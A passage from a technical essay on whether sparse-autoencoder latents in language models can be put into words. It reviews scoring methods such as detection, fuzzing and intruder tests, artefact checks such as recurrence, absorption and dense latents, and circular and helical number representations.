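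The same description can do well on one score and badly on another. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a latent described roughly as verbs that link a subject to further information. The description scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the judge could recognise a marked "is" as such a verb, but only 0.43 on detection, because such verbs occur almost everywhere. A description of another latent as web links containing query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The judge could recognise a marked link, but could not predict which parts of a link would activate the latent.

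In an invented example of detection, a judge has the description "mentions of delayed trains" and 100 new texts, 50 that activate the latent and 50 that do not. It accepts 45 of the active texts (hits) and 10 of the inactive ones (false alarms).

```
share of active texts accepted:      45 / 50 = 0.90
share of inactive texts rejected:    40 / 50 = 0.80
balanced accuracy:                   (0.90 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.85
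```

Guessing gives 0.5 on average, so 0.85 is a good score. But the description is less useful on ordinary text, where the latent is rarely active. If the latent is active in one text out of a thousand, then among 100,000 texts the judge would accept 90 of the 100 active ones and 19,980 of the 99,900 inactive ones. More than 99% of the texts it accepted would be false positives.

A good score also doesn't mean that the description is exactly right. In a post from July 2024, the research group EleutherAI discussed a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but random inactive texts seldom contain "stop", so the judge would rarely make the mistake that reveals the problem. "Stop after don't" is too narrow because it would miss the texts with "won't".

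### What a low score can mean

Suppose the description of another latent gets 30 hits and 25 false alarms, a balanced accuracy of 0.55. A judge that tossed a coin for each text would score at least that much about 18% of the time, so the description may be worthless. There are several possible reasons:

- The texts share something that a phrase could express, such as a word ending or a tone, and the model that wrote the description overlooked it.
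- The latent is active on a jumble of texts, because the SAE learned it badly.
- The pattern extends over more text than a 32-token excerpt contains, or the judge is too weak to apply a good description.
- The latent has a simple effect on what the model writes next but no simple pattern in what came before.
- No phrase would do, and the latent needs a formula, examples, or something beyond human concepts.

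Only the last of these causes is evidence that a feature can't be described in words, and the score alone can't distinguish it from the others. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool for sorting such failures by cause and applied it to 16,384 latents of Gemma 2 9B. Three models describe each latent independently. For some of the latents, a researcher looks for the pattern in the texts before reading the descriptions, checks whether any of the models found it, and labels the latent by hand. A classifier trained on those labels sorts the rest.

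Some latents that look indescribable can be described plainly by their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words to do with reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, because to predict when it is active, the judge would have to work out when the model is about to write such a word. The researchers also scored descriptions of what latents do when someone switches them on, and latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better than those with high ones.

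### How many latents pass

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues relied mainly on human judgement. One author, working blind, scored latents and neurons from a one-layer language model on a rubric covering confidence in the explanation, its specificity, and its consistency with the activations. The annotator scored each latent separately at different levels of activation, 412 intervals in all, to avoid looking only at the strongest examples. The researchers regarded a score above 8 as quite interpretable. The median interval for a latent scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which meant that the annotator could not form a hypothesis.

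Paulo and colleagues used a judge model and more than 500 latents, with 100 active and 100 inactive texts for each. They also gave the judge random descriptions, to see how high a meaningless one could score. The quartiles they report show how much the share of latents that pass depends on where one sets the pass mark for detection:

| Pass mark | Latents that pass with their own description | Latents that pass with a random description |
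|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | more than 75% | 50% |
| 0.58 | more than 75% | 25% |
| 0.63 | 75% | less than 25% |
| 0.74 | 50% | less than 25% |
| 0.85 | 25% | less than 25% |

Most latents therefore have a somewhat informative description, but only a quarter have one that sorts 85% of the texts correctly. An untrained SAE with random weights had a median score of 0.54, so the invented latent's score of 0.55 would be typical there.

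The share of latents that pass depends as much on which latents the researchers leave out as on the pass mark. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, sampled 10,000 latents from an SAE with a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. They kept the 2,061 that were active often enough to test and that stayed active on short excerpts of the texts. Of these, 1,347 (65%) scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test, a far larger share than the table would suggest. But the other 7,939 latents have no score, so the share of all 10,000 that would pass could be anywhere from 13% to 93%.

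The figures from 2026 are mostly averages. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found mean detection scores between 0.655 and 0.688 for Pythia-160M, a small open model, depending on which of four text collections they used. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a mean accuracy of 0.866 over 100 neurons in a model built so that only a few neurons are active at a time, and no SAE is needed. That average was 43% higher than for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. These models are all much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the figures don't settle whether more capable models have a larger share of indescribable states.

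Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, ran a harder task on more than 600 SAEs. The judge receives a description and three texts, one each from the lowest, middle and highest thirds of the latent's activations, and has to rank them by activation. Guessing among the six possible orders succeeds 17% of the time. The judge succeeded 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents that contribute most to the SAE's total activation, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The latents that contribute most to the reconstruction were therefore slightly harder to describe than the others, a pattern that appeared in about two thirds of the SAEs.

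A low score on a single test is weak evidence that a particular latent is indescribable, a problem that average scores don't reveal. Van der Ben and colleagues measured the fraction of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. When they repeated the detection test with a new random draw of example texts, the fraction was 0.18 for Pythia-160M and 0.07 for Apertus-8B, a larger open model. The ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as expected by chance. Scores were more consistent when the researchers changed the model that wrote the descriptions (0.75 and 0.85).

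Small samples make this worse. *C²R* (2026), a study of SAE training, described each latent from 15 texts and tested the description on 15 others, so a single text can change a latent's score by almost 0.07. The judge was reliable, matching human answers 97.3% of the time. Researchers should attribute a failure to the latent itself only if it recurs across several independent samples of texts.

Studies also disagree somewhat about which score to trust. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the texts, and fuzzing scores correlated most closely with those ratings (0.69, against 0.59 for detection). Van der Ben and colleagues found that rewording the descriptions changed the order of the fuzzing scores (0.24 and 0.27 on the same scale as before) but largely preserved the order of the detection scores (0.82 and 0.93). A test of whether words can describe a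 latent should not depend that heavily on the choice between equivalent wordings, so detection seems safer when only one score is available.

### Weak activations

The share of latents that pass also falls when the texts activate them only weakly. Bricken and colleagues found that explanations fit strong activations better than weak ones. EleutherAI later reported an average balanced accuracy of 76% for its descriptions, but accuracy could fall below 40% for weak activations.

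Part of the decline comes from how researchers choose the examples. The same latent can look describable or indescribable depending on which examples the writer receives. Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions written from a latent's strongest examples with descriptions written from its whole range. For one latent, the strongest examples led to a description about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. The wider sample also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and a description that covered them raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. For another latent, the wider sample lowered the score. The strongest examples were clearly about food, often leftovers, and that description scored 0.89, but the wider sample led to a vague statement about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

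Detection also measures only whether a latent is active, not how strongly. Zhang and Wang tested how much this matters with 80 artificial latents. For each latent, they wrote one correct description and one that swapped the texts that activate it strongly with those that activate it moderately. The correct description scored higher in all 80 cases on their ranking task, but in at most 22 when scoring considered only whether the latent was active. If a latent represents a matter of degree, such as how formal a text is, a description can pass detection and still leave out most of what the latent represents.

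### Texts that fit the description but leave the latent inactive

Automated interpretation starts from texts that activate a latent, so it can overlook similar texts that don't. Tian and colleagues tested for this by measuring *feature sensitivity*, the probability that a latent is active on a text that resembles its known examples. They gave a language model 15 activating excerpts, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many activated the latent. They didn't use a description of the latent, so a bad description could not distort the result.

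Most latents did well. But of the 1,347 latents that had scored at least 0.9 on the automated test, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, annotators who did not know where each text came from compared 62 of the texts that had failed to activate their latent with the latent's real examples. They rated 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the examples, nearly the same as for texts that did activate the latent (83%).

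Here the description covers many texts on which the latent is inactive, whereas the Golden Gate Bridge latent is active on many texts that its name doesn't cover. Some difference between the "indistinguishable" texts determines which ones activate the latent, but the description leaves it out and the human annotators didn't find it. The difference could be one that nobody has a word for, or it could be an accident of the SAE. There is some reason to think it is often an accident. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in SAEs with a million, all trained on the same layer of the same model. If the missing distinctions came from the model, the size of the dictionary should matter less. Kim and colleagues describe one way such accidents arise, when two latents arbitrarily divide a single concept, such as mathematical terms.

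### Replacing a layer with its descriptions

The tests so far take one latent at a time and give the judge a balanced set of texts. EleutherAI ran a much more demanding test. It replaced an SAE's encoder with a language model that had only the descriptions of the latents, then put the rebuilt activations back into Gemma 2 9B. If the descriptions captured everything that mattered, Gemma should have kept working almost as before.

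In preliminary experiments, replacing the whole encoder in this way almost completely destroyed the model's performance. The researchers then divided the task into parts to find out where it went wrong.

| Part of the task | What the descriptions achieved | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the active latents | 42% of them, or 44% with a larger judge | More than half, unless the strongest are among them |
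| Recognise the inactive latents | About 90% of them | At least 99.9% |
| Predict how strong an active latent is | Correlation of 0.16 to 0.21 with the true strength | A close match |

The errors in the middle row hurt the result most. Only about 50 of the 131,000 latents are active at a given token, so a judge that is wrong about 10% of the inactive ones turns on about 13,000 latents that should be off. The researchers tried keeping only the predictions in which the judge had more than 99.9% confidence, but this didn't help. About 170 latents remained, and hardly any of them were active.

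The result shows how far a set of short descriptions is from a full account of a layer, but it is weaker evidence that the layer contains things no words could describe. Some of the errors came from the judge model. When the researchers gave it each description's fuzzing score, the share of active latents it identified rose from 42% to 58%, though the descriptions had not changed. Both judges were Llama 3.1 models from 2024, and stronger ones might do better. The SAE also loses information before its latents are described. In earlier work on GPT-4, inserting an SAE with 16 million latents worsened the model's predictions as much as cutting its training compute by 90% would have.

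The errors were also less harmful where activations were strong. The judge recognised most of the highly active latents, and when the researchers kept only the most active 20% of latents at each token, the model's predictions stayed reasonably close to those with the full SAE. Descriptions can therefore capture the main content of a state while missing most of its weakly active latents. This gives evaluators reason to treat a list of labelled latents as a partial account of what the model is representing.

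### Judging without a description

All of the description scores are based on the assumption that if a latent can be understood, its meaning can be stated briefly. Paulo and Belrose (2025) reject this assumption in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They count a latent as interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively, well enough to tell texts that activate it from texts that don't, even if the person can't put that meaning into words. Latents that people can understand from examples but not from a phrase belong to the third grade of wordlessness.

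Paulo and Belrose's *intruder test* measures this directly. The judge receives five short texts, four of which activate the latent to a similar degree, and has to pick out the one that doesn't. The activating tokens are marked in the four texts, and random tokens are marked in the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents from the very small language model SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the activations were strongest. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also took the test, and its scores on the latents correlated with the humans' scores (0.84) but were usually somewhat lower. The results showed no sign of latents that a language model could understand and a person could not.

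Taken together, the two kinds of test can separate cases that a description score alone runs together:

| | A description predicts the activations | No description does |
|---|---|---|
| **Judges find the intruder** | A phrase suffices | Examples may suffice where phrases fail, or the writer missed a good phrase |
| **Judges miss the intruder** | The pattern is hard to notice but easy to state, such as "words with seven letters" | The latent may be noise, a fragment, a mathematical quantity or an alien concept |

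The third grade would show up in the top right cell. If many latents belonged there, intruder scores and description scores should agree poorly. On the 56 latents, human intruder scores had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing and 0.50 with detection. These correlations leave room for latents that people understand but cannot describe. However, fuzzing agreed with the intruder test, which uses no words, about as well as it agreed with detection (0.71), which relies on the same descriptions as fuzzing. The intruder test's correlation with detection may be lower because the intruder test and fuzzing both mark particular tokens and detection doesn't. That correlation is also imprecise because there are so few latents, and its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.67.

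So the comparison gives little support to the idea that the third grade is common in a model of this size. It doesn't rule out a handful of such latents, since a few exceptions would barely change a correlation. The intruder test may also miss them, because four examples may be too few to convey an unfamiliar concept. The grandmasters who learned AlphaZero's concepts had a course of positions to study. To make a convincing case for a particular latent, researchers would have to show that people can reliably find the intruder among new texts, have those same people describe the latent, and show that others given only the descriptions can't predict when it is active.

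## Telling a concept without a word from an artefact of the method

A latent that nobody can describe may stand for a concept without a word, or it may be a by-product of training the SAE. Researchers can look for such artefacts without describing the latent, by changing the SAE, the text or the model and checking whether the latent still appears.

### Retraining from another random start

An SAE starts training with random weights. If a latent stands for something in the model, a second SAE with a different random start should usually learn it too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They matched each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible on average. They measured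 similarity by the cosine of the angle between the latents' directions, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Only 42% of the latents had a counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7. In SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% did. Among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

Latents that recurred had better descriptions on average, but some that did not recur also had very good ones. One latent was described as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. This description had a detection score of 0.865, but the latent's cosine with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Failing to recur is therefore a different defect from being hard to describe.

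Checking whether a latent recurs in a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) can mislead, because two SAEs may capture the same structure with different latents. Suppose a model represents something as a position in a plane. Three latents pointing 120 degrees apart can reconstruct any position. A second SAE might learn the same three latents rotated by 60 degrees, which can also reconstruct any position. Each latent then has a cosine of 0.5 with its nearest counterparts, so none counts as recurring, although both SAEs have captured the whole plane.

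Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found signs of this in GPT-2. They trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their random start. About 52% of the latents recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. Ten times more training only reduced the share of these unstable latents to about 8%. But as a group, the unstable latents occupied much the same region of activation space in every SAE. The researchers then built artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 recurred almost every time. The researchers do not claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

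If an undescribable latent does not recur, researchers have little reason to treat it as a unit that the model uses. They should still check whether the region around it recurs, because the region, rather than the latent, may need a description. They can also try another kind of SAE. In the same GPT-2 layer, only 0.3% of latents were unstable in SAEs with a sparsity penalty, although these SAEs recovered less of the variance (0.83) than SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active (0.89).

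### Changing the size of the dictionary

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 latents. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Latents that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE lacked, while those that made it worse duplicated information it already had.

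Many latents in the second group were rearrangements of latents in the smaller SAE. Sometimes one latent had split into several more specific ones, and sometimes several had merged. Merging lowers the sparsity penalty, as with the spare latent for A and B in the toy network. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a large SAE learns nine latents for the combinations of three colours and three shapes, although the network has only six features.

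To split merged latents, the researchers trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose inputs are the directions in another SAE's dictionary. It reconstructed 49,152 directions from 2,304 parts, using about four parts for each. A latent for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

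People have a name for the Einstein combination because they know of Einstein. A latent that combined electricity, Ireland and words starting with R would probably look like a jumble, even though each part is easy to describe. Decomposing an indescribable latent can therefore show that it is a mixture of ordinary features. But the parts recovered only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so even a latent with well-labelled parts may contain something the labels leave out.

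### Latents with exceptions

Some latents seem to follow a simple rule but have exceptions with no obvious explanation. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) traces many of these exceptions to *feature absorption*, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. This happens when one feature never occurs without another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so a latent for "short" can activate while the latent for words starting with S stays inactive.

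Suppose that the features "starts with S" and "short" have directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. An SAE can rebuild the activation for "short" from two separate latents. Alternatively, it can use one latent that points along the sum of the two directions, which has length 1.41. With the usual sparsity penalty, the second solution is cheaper:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
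| Active on "sand" | "Starts with S" at strength 1 | "Starts with S" at strength 1 |
| Active on "short" | "Starts with S" at 1 and "short" at 1 | "Short" at 1.41 |
| Penalty on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

Both solutions rebuild the activations perfectly, but with absorption, the latent for "starts with S" is inactive on a word that starts with S. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy SAE with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only together with a second, broader one, the broader feature's latent was inactive whenever the narrower feature was present.

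The researchers found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One latent was active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", which activated a latent for that word instead. The direction of the "short" latent contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's did, but the "short" latent was about five times as strongly active. Removing the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for S when it had to give the first letter of "short". When the researchers first took out the latent's "starts with S" component, removing the rest had no significant effect. The model's information about the first letter had therefore passed through the "short" latent.

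Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, and more often in larger and sparser ones. It may explain why some texts fit a latent's description but don't activate it. An expert using Kim and colleagues' diagnostic tool found a latent with a similar gap. It was active on words beginning with "sta" except "state", which had its own latent. A researcher who sees only the first latent could spend a long time looking for a concept that includes "station", "static" and "Stanford" but excludes "state". Looking for other latents that are active on the exceptions would quickly explain the gap.

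### Adding an adjective

A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents active on "shovel" should mostly stay active when the text says "yellow shovel". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* by adding up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns and comparing the latents active on the noun. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the original latents became inactive. The losses grew with the number of adjectives and were often larger in later layers.

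Absorption does not seem to be the main cause, since SAEs designed to reduce it showed similar losses. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, so the model may have represented those features and then stopped representing them. On the noun itself, around 80% of these latents had fallen close to the threshold for switching on, and few were strongly negative. A small change in the activation may therefore turn such a latent on or off.

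If a latent is active on one phrase and inactive on a nearly identical one, its activating texts can look arbitrary. Researchers can guard against this by checking how strong the latent was just before the cut-off. But an unstable latent isn't necessarily an artefact, because the model may really represent a yellow shovel differently from a shovel. The latents that became inactive had slightly lower description scores than those that stayed active. Bolik and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that some may belong to computations that depend heavily on context and are hard to put into words.

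### Blaming the description or the latent

A description of a latent may also fail because the model that wrote it missed something. Three experts used Kim and colleagues' tool to separate these failures from faulty latents. Each expert labelled about a hundred latents by hand, and the tool's classifier labelled the rest.

| Verdict | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well described | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
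| The descriptions missed a pattern | 801 | 1,430 | 1,410 |
| No coherent pattern in the texts | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Two latents divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

According to all three experts, more than 80% of the failures came from latents with no coherent pattern, and at most 16% from poor descriptions. But the classifier's labels are unreliable. The researchers compared them with more careful labels for 233 latents, using a score that averages over the categories and is 1 for perfect agreement. The experts' own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. Among the latents that the experts labelled by hand, there were still two to four times as many with no coherent pattern as with a missed pattern.

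These results make it less likely that better descriptions would fix most of the failures, but they don't show that the remaining latents are noise. The experts had no category for a coherent concept that people can't recognise, so they would have put a latent for one in the third row of the table. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that latents with a clear effect on the model's output but no clear pattern in its input may need their own category.

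### Changing the latent and watching the behaviour

A latent can pass all of these checks and still have no effect on what the model does. Researchers test for an effect by setting the latent to zero or adding its direction to the activations. They need a comparison, because almost any large enough disturbance changes a model's output.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared latents that recur across random starts (stable) with latents that don't (unstable). They removed groups of each kind and measured how much worse GPT-2 became at predicting the next token. They removed four times as many unstable latents because these were active less often, but removing the stable ones still harmed prediction considerably more. The unstable latents therefore matter less to the model as a group, though a few of them could still matter a great deal.

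A latent that affects behaviour is not necessarily a concept, since fragments affect behaviour too. It helps to find out which part of the latent's direction causes the effect, as Chanin and colleagues did with "short". If the effect disappears when researchers remove a component that already has a name, the latent is not evidence of an unnamed concept.

### Descriptions of a network that has learned nothing

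A good description doesn't prove that a model has the concept described. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of about the same size and trained SAEs on the result. They also trained SAEs on Pythia models saved before any training. A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE, and a judge scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained one. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower.

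Even an untrained network turns the same word into the same numbers each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word. In one untrained network, a latent was active on the word "papers", and its description mentioned academic papers, court documents and printed materials. The network had learned nothing about documents, and one of the texts that activated the latent most strongly was about sandpaper. When the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, the scores for the latents' descriptions fell to near chance.

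In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while most in the random networks still responded to only one or a few. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different words and still had accurate descriptions. Recurrence also helps distinguish trained models from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random version of GPT-2, most of the stable latents disappeared, although descriptions could still score highly.

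Random networks also provide a baseline for how often descriptions fail. Heap and colleagues found that the more words a random network's latent responded to, the worse its description tended to be. So some latents are hard to describe even in a network that has learned no concepts. Researchers who report the percentage of a trained model's latents that nobody can describe should also report the percentage for a randomised copy of the model.

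### Dense latents

Some latents that look like artefacts have a function. Each latent in an SAE is supposed to be active on only a small share of tokens, but some are active on 10% to 50% of them. These *dense latents* are hard to interpret from the texts that activate them, and researchers suspected they were artefacts of training.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents, which activate on many tokens, are an artefact of training a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They removed the directions that the dense latents covered from Gemma 2 2B's activations, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared again. The dense latents therefore came from something in the model's activations.

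Sun and colleagues then worked out what many of these latents do. Some track how far the current token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others raise or lower the chance of every token that starts with a particular letter. For one such latent, 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most began with R. Another group lies in directions with little direct influence on which token comes next. Removing one of these latents changed how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens. The change was much smaller when the researchers froze the step that rescales activations before the output, so the latent seems to adjust the model's confidence through that step.

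None of these functions is alien, and researchers found most of them by measuring positions and outputs rather than by asking what the activating texts were about. A harder case is a group of latents that come in opposing pairs and seem to mark whichever topic is current. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers steered the model towards one side of a pair and asked a judge which side the continuation resembled. The judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when given examples from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when given examples from other texts.

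If such latents mark whatever the current topic is, no fixed word could name what they represent, just as "she" does not refer to one fixed person, but we can still describe their role. Sun and colleagues could not rule out that each latent instead has one constant meaning that is too abstract for anyone to have recognised.

### What never enters the dictionary

All of these checks start from a latent, so they can't find structure that the SAE failed to learn. For example, Leask and colleagues' SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", but their SAE with 768 had nothing similar. The larger SAE had 657 latents with no close counterpart in the smaller one. Larger SAEs have lower reconstruction error, but the gains shrink as they grow. Going from 768 to 98,304 latents cut the error by 58%, and the last doubling cut it by only about 6%.

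Some of the remaining error may come from features that a larger dictionary would include. Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, separated the error into two parts:

```
x − x̂  =  B x  +  r(x)

x        the activation
x̂        the SAE's reconstruction of it
B x      the part of the error that a linear function of x predicts
r(x)     the nonlinear part, which is whatever remains
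```

If the SAE has no latent for a feature's direction, the error will contain that direction whenever the feature is present, and a linear function of the activation can predict that part of the error. The nonlinear part, which a linear function cannot predict, is harder to explain. It could come from the SAE's own mistakes, such as latents that activate at the wrong strength, or from structure in the model that does not consist of separate directions.

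Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part. The SAE for the nonlinear part reconstructed its target less well, and its latents were less interpretable. The size of the nonlinear part was also harder to predict from the activation, which led them to suggest that it contains fewer features not yet learned. This points to the SAE's own mistakes as the main source of the nonlinear part. But one would also expect an alien concept that an SAE can't represent to appear there, and poor interpretability would not distinguish it from noise.

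### A checklist and what it does to estimates of frequency

| Check | Result that suggests an artefact | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the SAE from several random starts | No similar latent appears | The surrounding region recurs |
| Use other dictionary sizes and take the latent apart | Its parts have plain descriptions | The parts leave some of it out |
| Look for latents active on its exceptions | Together, the latents follow a simple rule | The rule has other exceptions |
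| Make small changes to the text | It switches off after barely passing the cut-off | The model represents the new phrase differently |
| Have several models and people describe it | One of them finds the pattern, so the earlier descriptions were at fault | The pattern covers only its strongest activations |
| Remove it or add it | The effect is no larger than for random latents | It acts only together with other latents |
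| Train an SAE on a randomised copy of the model | Just as many latents resist description there | A few in the trained model are still genuine |

An undescribed latent that passes these checks deserves far more attention than one that has only failed a description test. In the earlier invented example, where 1% of latents were alien, about 3% of those that failed the description test were alien. If the checks remove 95% of the ordinary failures and 20% of the alien ones, 35% of the remaining latents are alien.

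No real figure of this kind is available, because none of these studies ran all the checks on the same latents. The percentage of latents without a good description is not a substitute, because it changes with the SAE's random initialization, dictionary size and type even when the model stays the same. It is also not an upper limit on the share of a model's concepts that lack words, since some of those concepts may be in the reconstruction error.

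One comparison is more reliable because it uses latents from the same SAEs. In both Pythia-160M and GPT-2, stable latents, which recur across random starts, have better descriptions than unstable ones. In GPT-2, 4.5 times as many of the stable latents as of the unstable ones had perfect scores. Poor descriptions are therefore more common among the latents most likely to be artefacts. This is some evidence that alien concepts are uncommon among the things SAEs recover from small models. It doesn't show how common they are in the reconstruction error, or in models as capable as the ones evaluators now question.

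## States that mathematics describes and everyday language does not

An SAE finds individual directions, so a latent that is hard to describe may be one piece of a shape that no single direction captures. Researchers have found several such shapes in language models, mostly circles and curves, and can write formulas for them. These shapes are the best-understood candidates for the second grade of wordlessness, in which people need a technical description to predict when a state will be present. Researchers can also use them to compare what a model did with its own description of what it did.

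### Days on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE latents with similar directions and looked at what each group reconstructed together. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group's reconstructions formed a circle with the days of the week in order, and another's did the same for the months. Neither coordinate of such a circle is a feature by itself, because the value of one limits the possible values of the other.

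Number the days from Monday = 1 and put day d at d/7 of a full turn, which is the point (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)). It is then possible to add days by turning. For Friday plus four days:

```
Friday           day 5, at 5/7 of a turn         (−0.22, −0.97)
add four days    turn by another 4/7
                 5/7 + 4/7 = 9/7 = one full turn + 2/7
Tuesday          day 2, at 2/7 of a turn         (−0.22,  0.97)
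```

A full turn leads back to the same place, so the week starts again without any need to subtract seven.

To see whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the researchers then moved the day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this pushed the models towards the answer for the new day almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation.

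The position on the circle therefore matters, but that doesn't show that a model adds by rotating it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only then converts 14 to February. The circle is present on the word "August", but the researchers could not find one at layer 18 of the last token, where the model combines the two inputs. When they copied the intermediate result into an ordinary addition problem, the model usually output the sum and never output a month. Sums of 9 and 21 stayed distinct, although both lead to September and would be the same point on a circle of twelve months.

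The points between days on the circle may not mean anything either. A point between Friday and Saturday could stand for Friday evening, and Engels and colleagues had found that phrases like "very late on" shift a day slightly towards the next one. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but phrases about the weather caused shifts just as large. Moving a day's activation halfway to its neighbour changed the time the model predicted for an event by at most about a minute, while an equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. When a sentence left two days open, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle rather than around it.

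Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a ring. They warn that the names of the days, each a single token, account for part of the pattern, and that a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently. If they are right about weekdays, each state has an ordinary name, and the word "Friday" leaves out less of the model's state than it first seemed to. The ring describes how the states relate to one another.

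### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have a more elaborate shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models with six to eight billion parameters add numbers from 0 to 99. They proposed this formula for the activation h on a number a:

```
h(a) = C · B(a)
B(a) = [ a,  cos(2πa/T),  sin(2πa/T)   for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100 ]
```

B(a) is a list of nine numbers, and C is a matrix, fitted to the model, that turns the list into a full activation. The first entry places a on a line. Each of the four pairs of entries after it places a on a circle, where positions repeat every T numbers. A line and one circle together make a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also call the version with four circles a helix.

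On each circle, adding means turning, as with the days. For 36 + 59:

| Circle repeats every | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | After adding | What follows about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | It is odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | It is 95, if the reading is precise |

The last circle would be enough if activations had no noise, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, whereas on the circle of 2 they are on opposite sides. Feucht and colleagues found two neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that track whether a sum is odd or even. Switching them off made the model give more probability to the numbers just above and below the right answer. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the parallel parts of this circuit as ambiguous alone and decisive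 only together.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the formula by giving a model a problem with the wrong first number and then replacing the activation on that number. At the best layer of GPT-J, inserting the true activation for the right number raised the score of the right answer by 8.34, and inserting the activation predicted by the formula raised it by 7.21. Inserting a nine-number summary that assumes no particular shape raised it by 6.13, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. Removing the helix from the activation harmed addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

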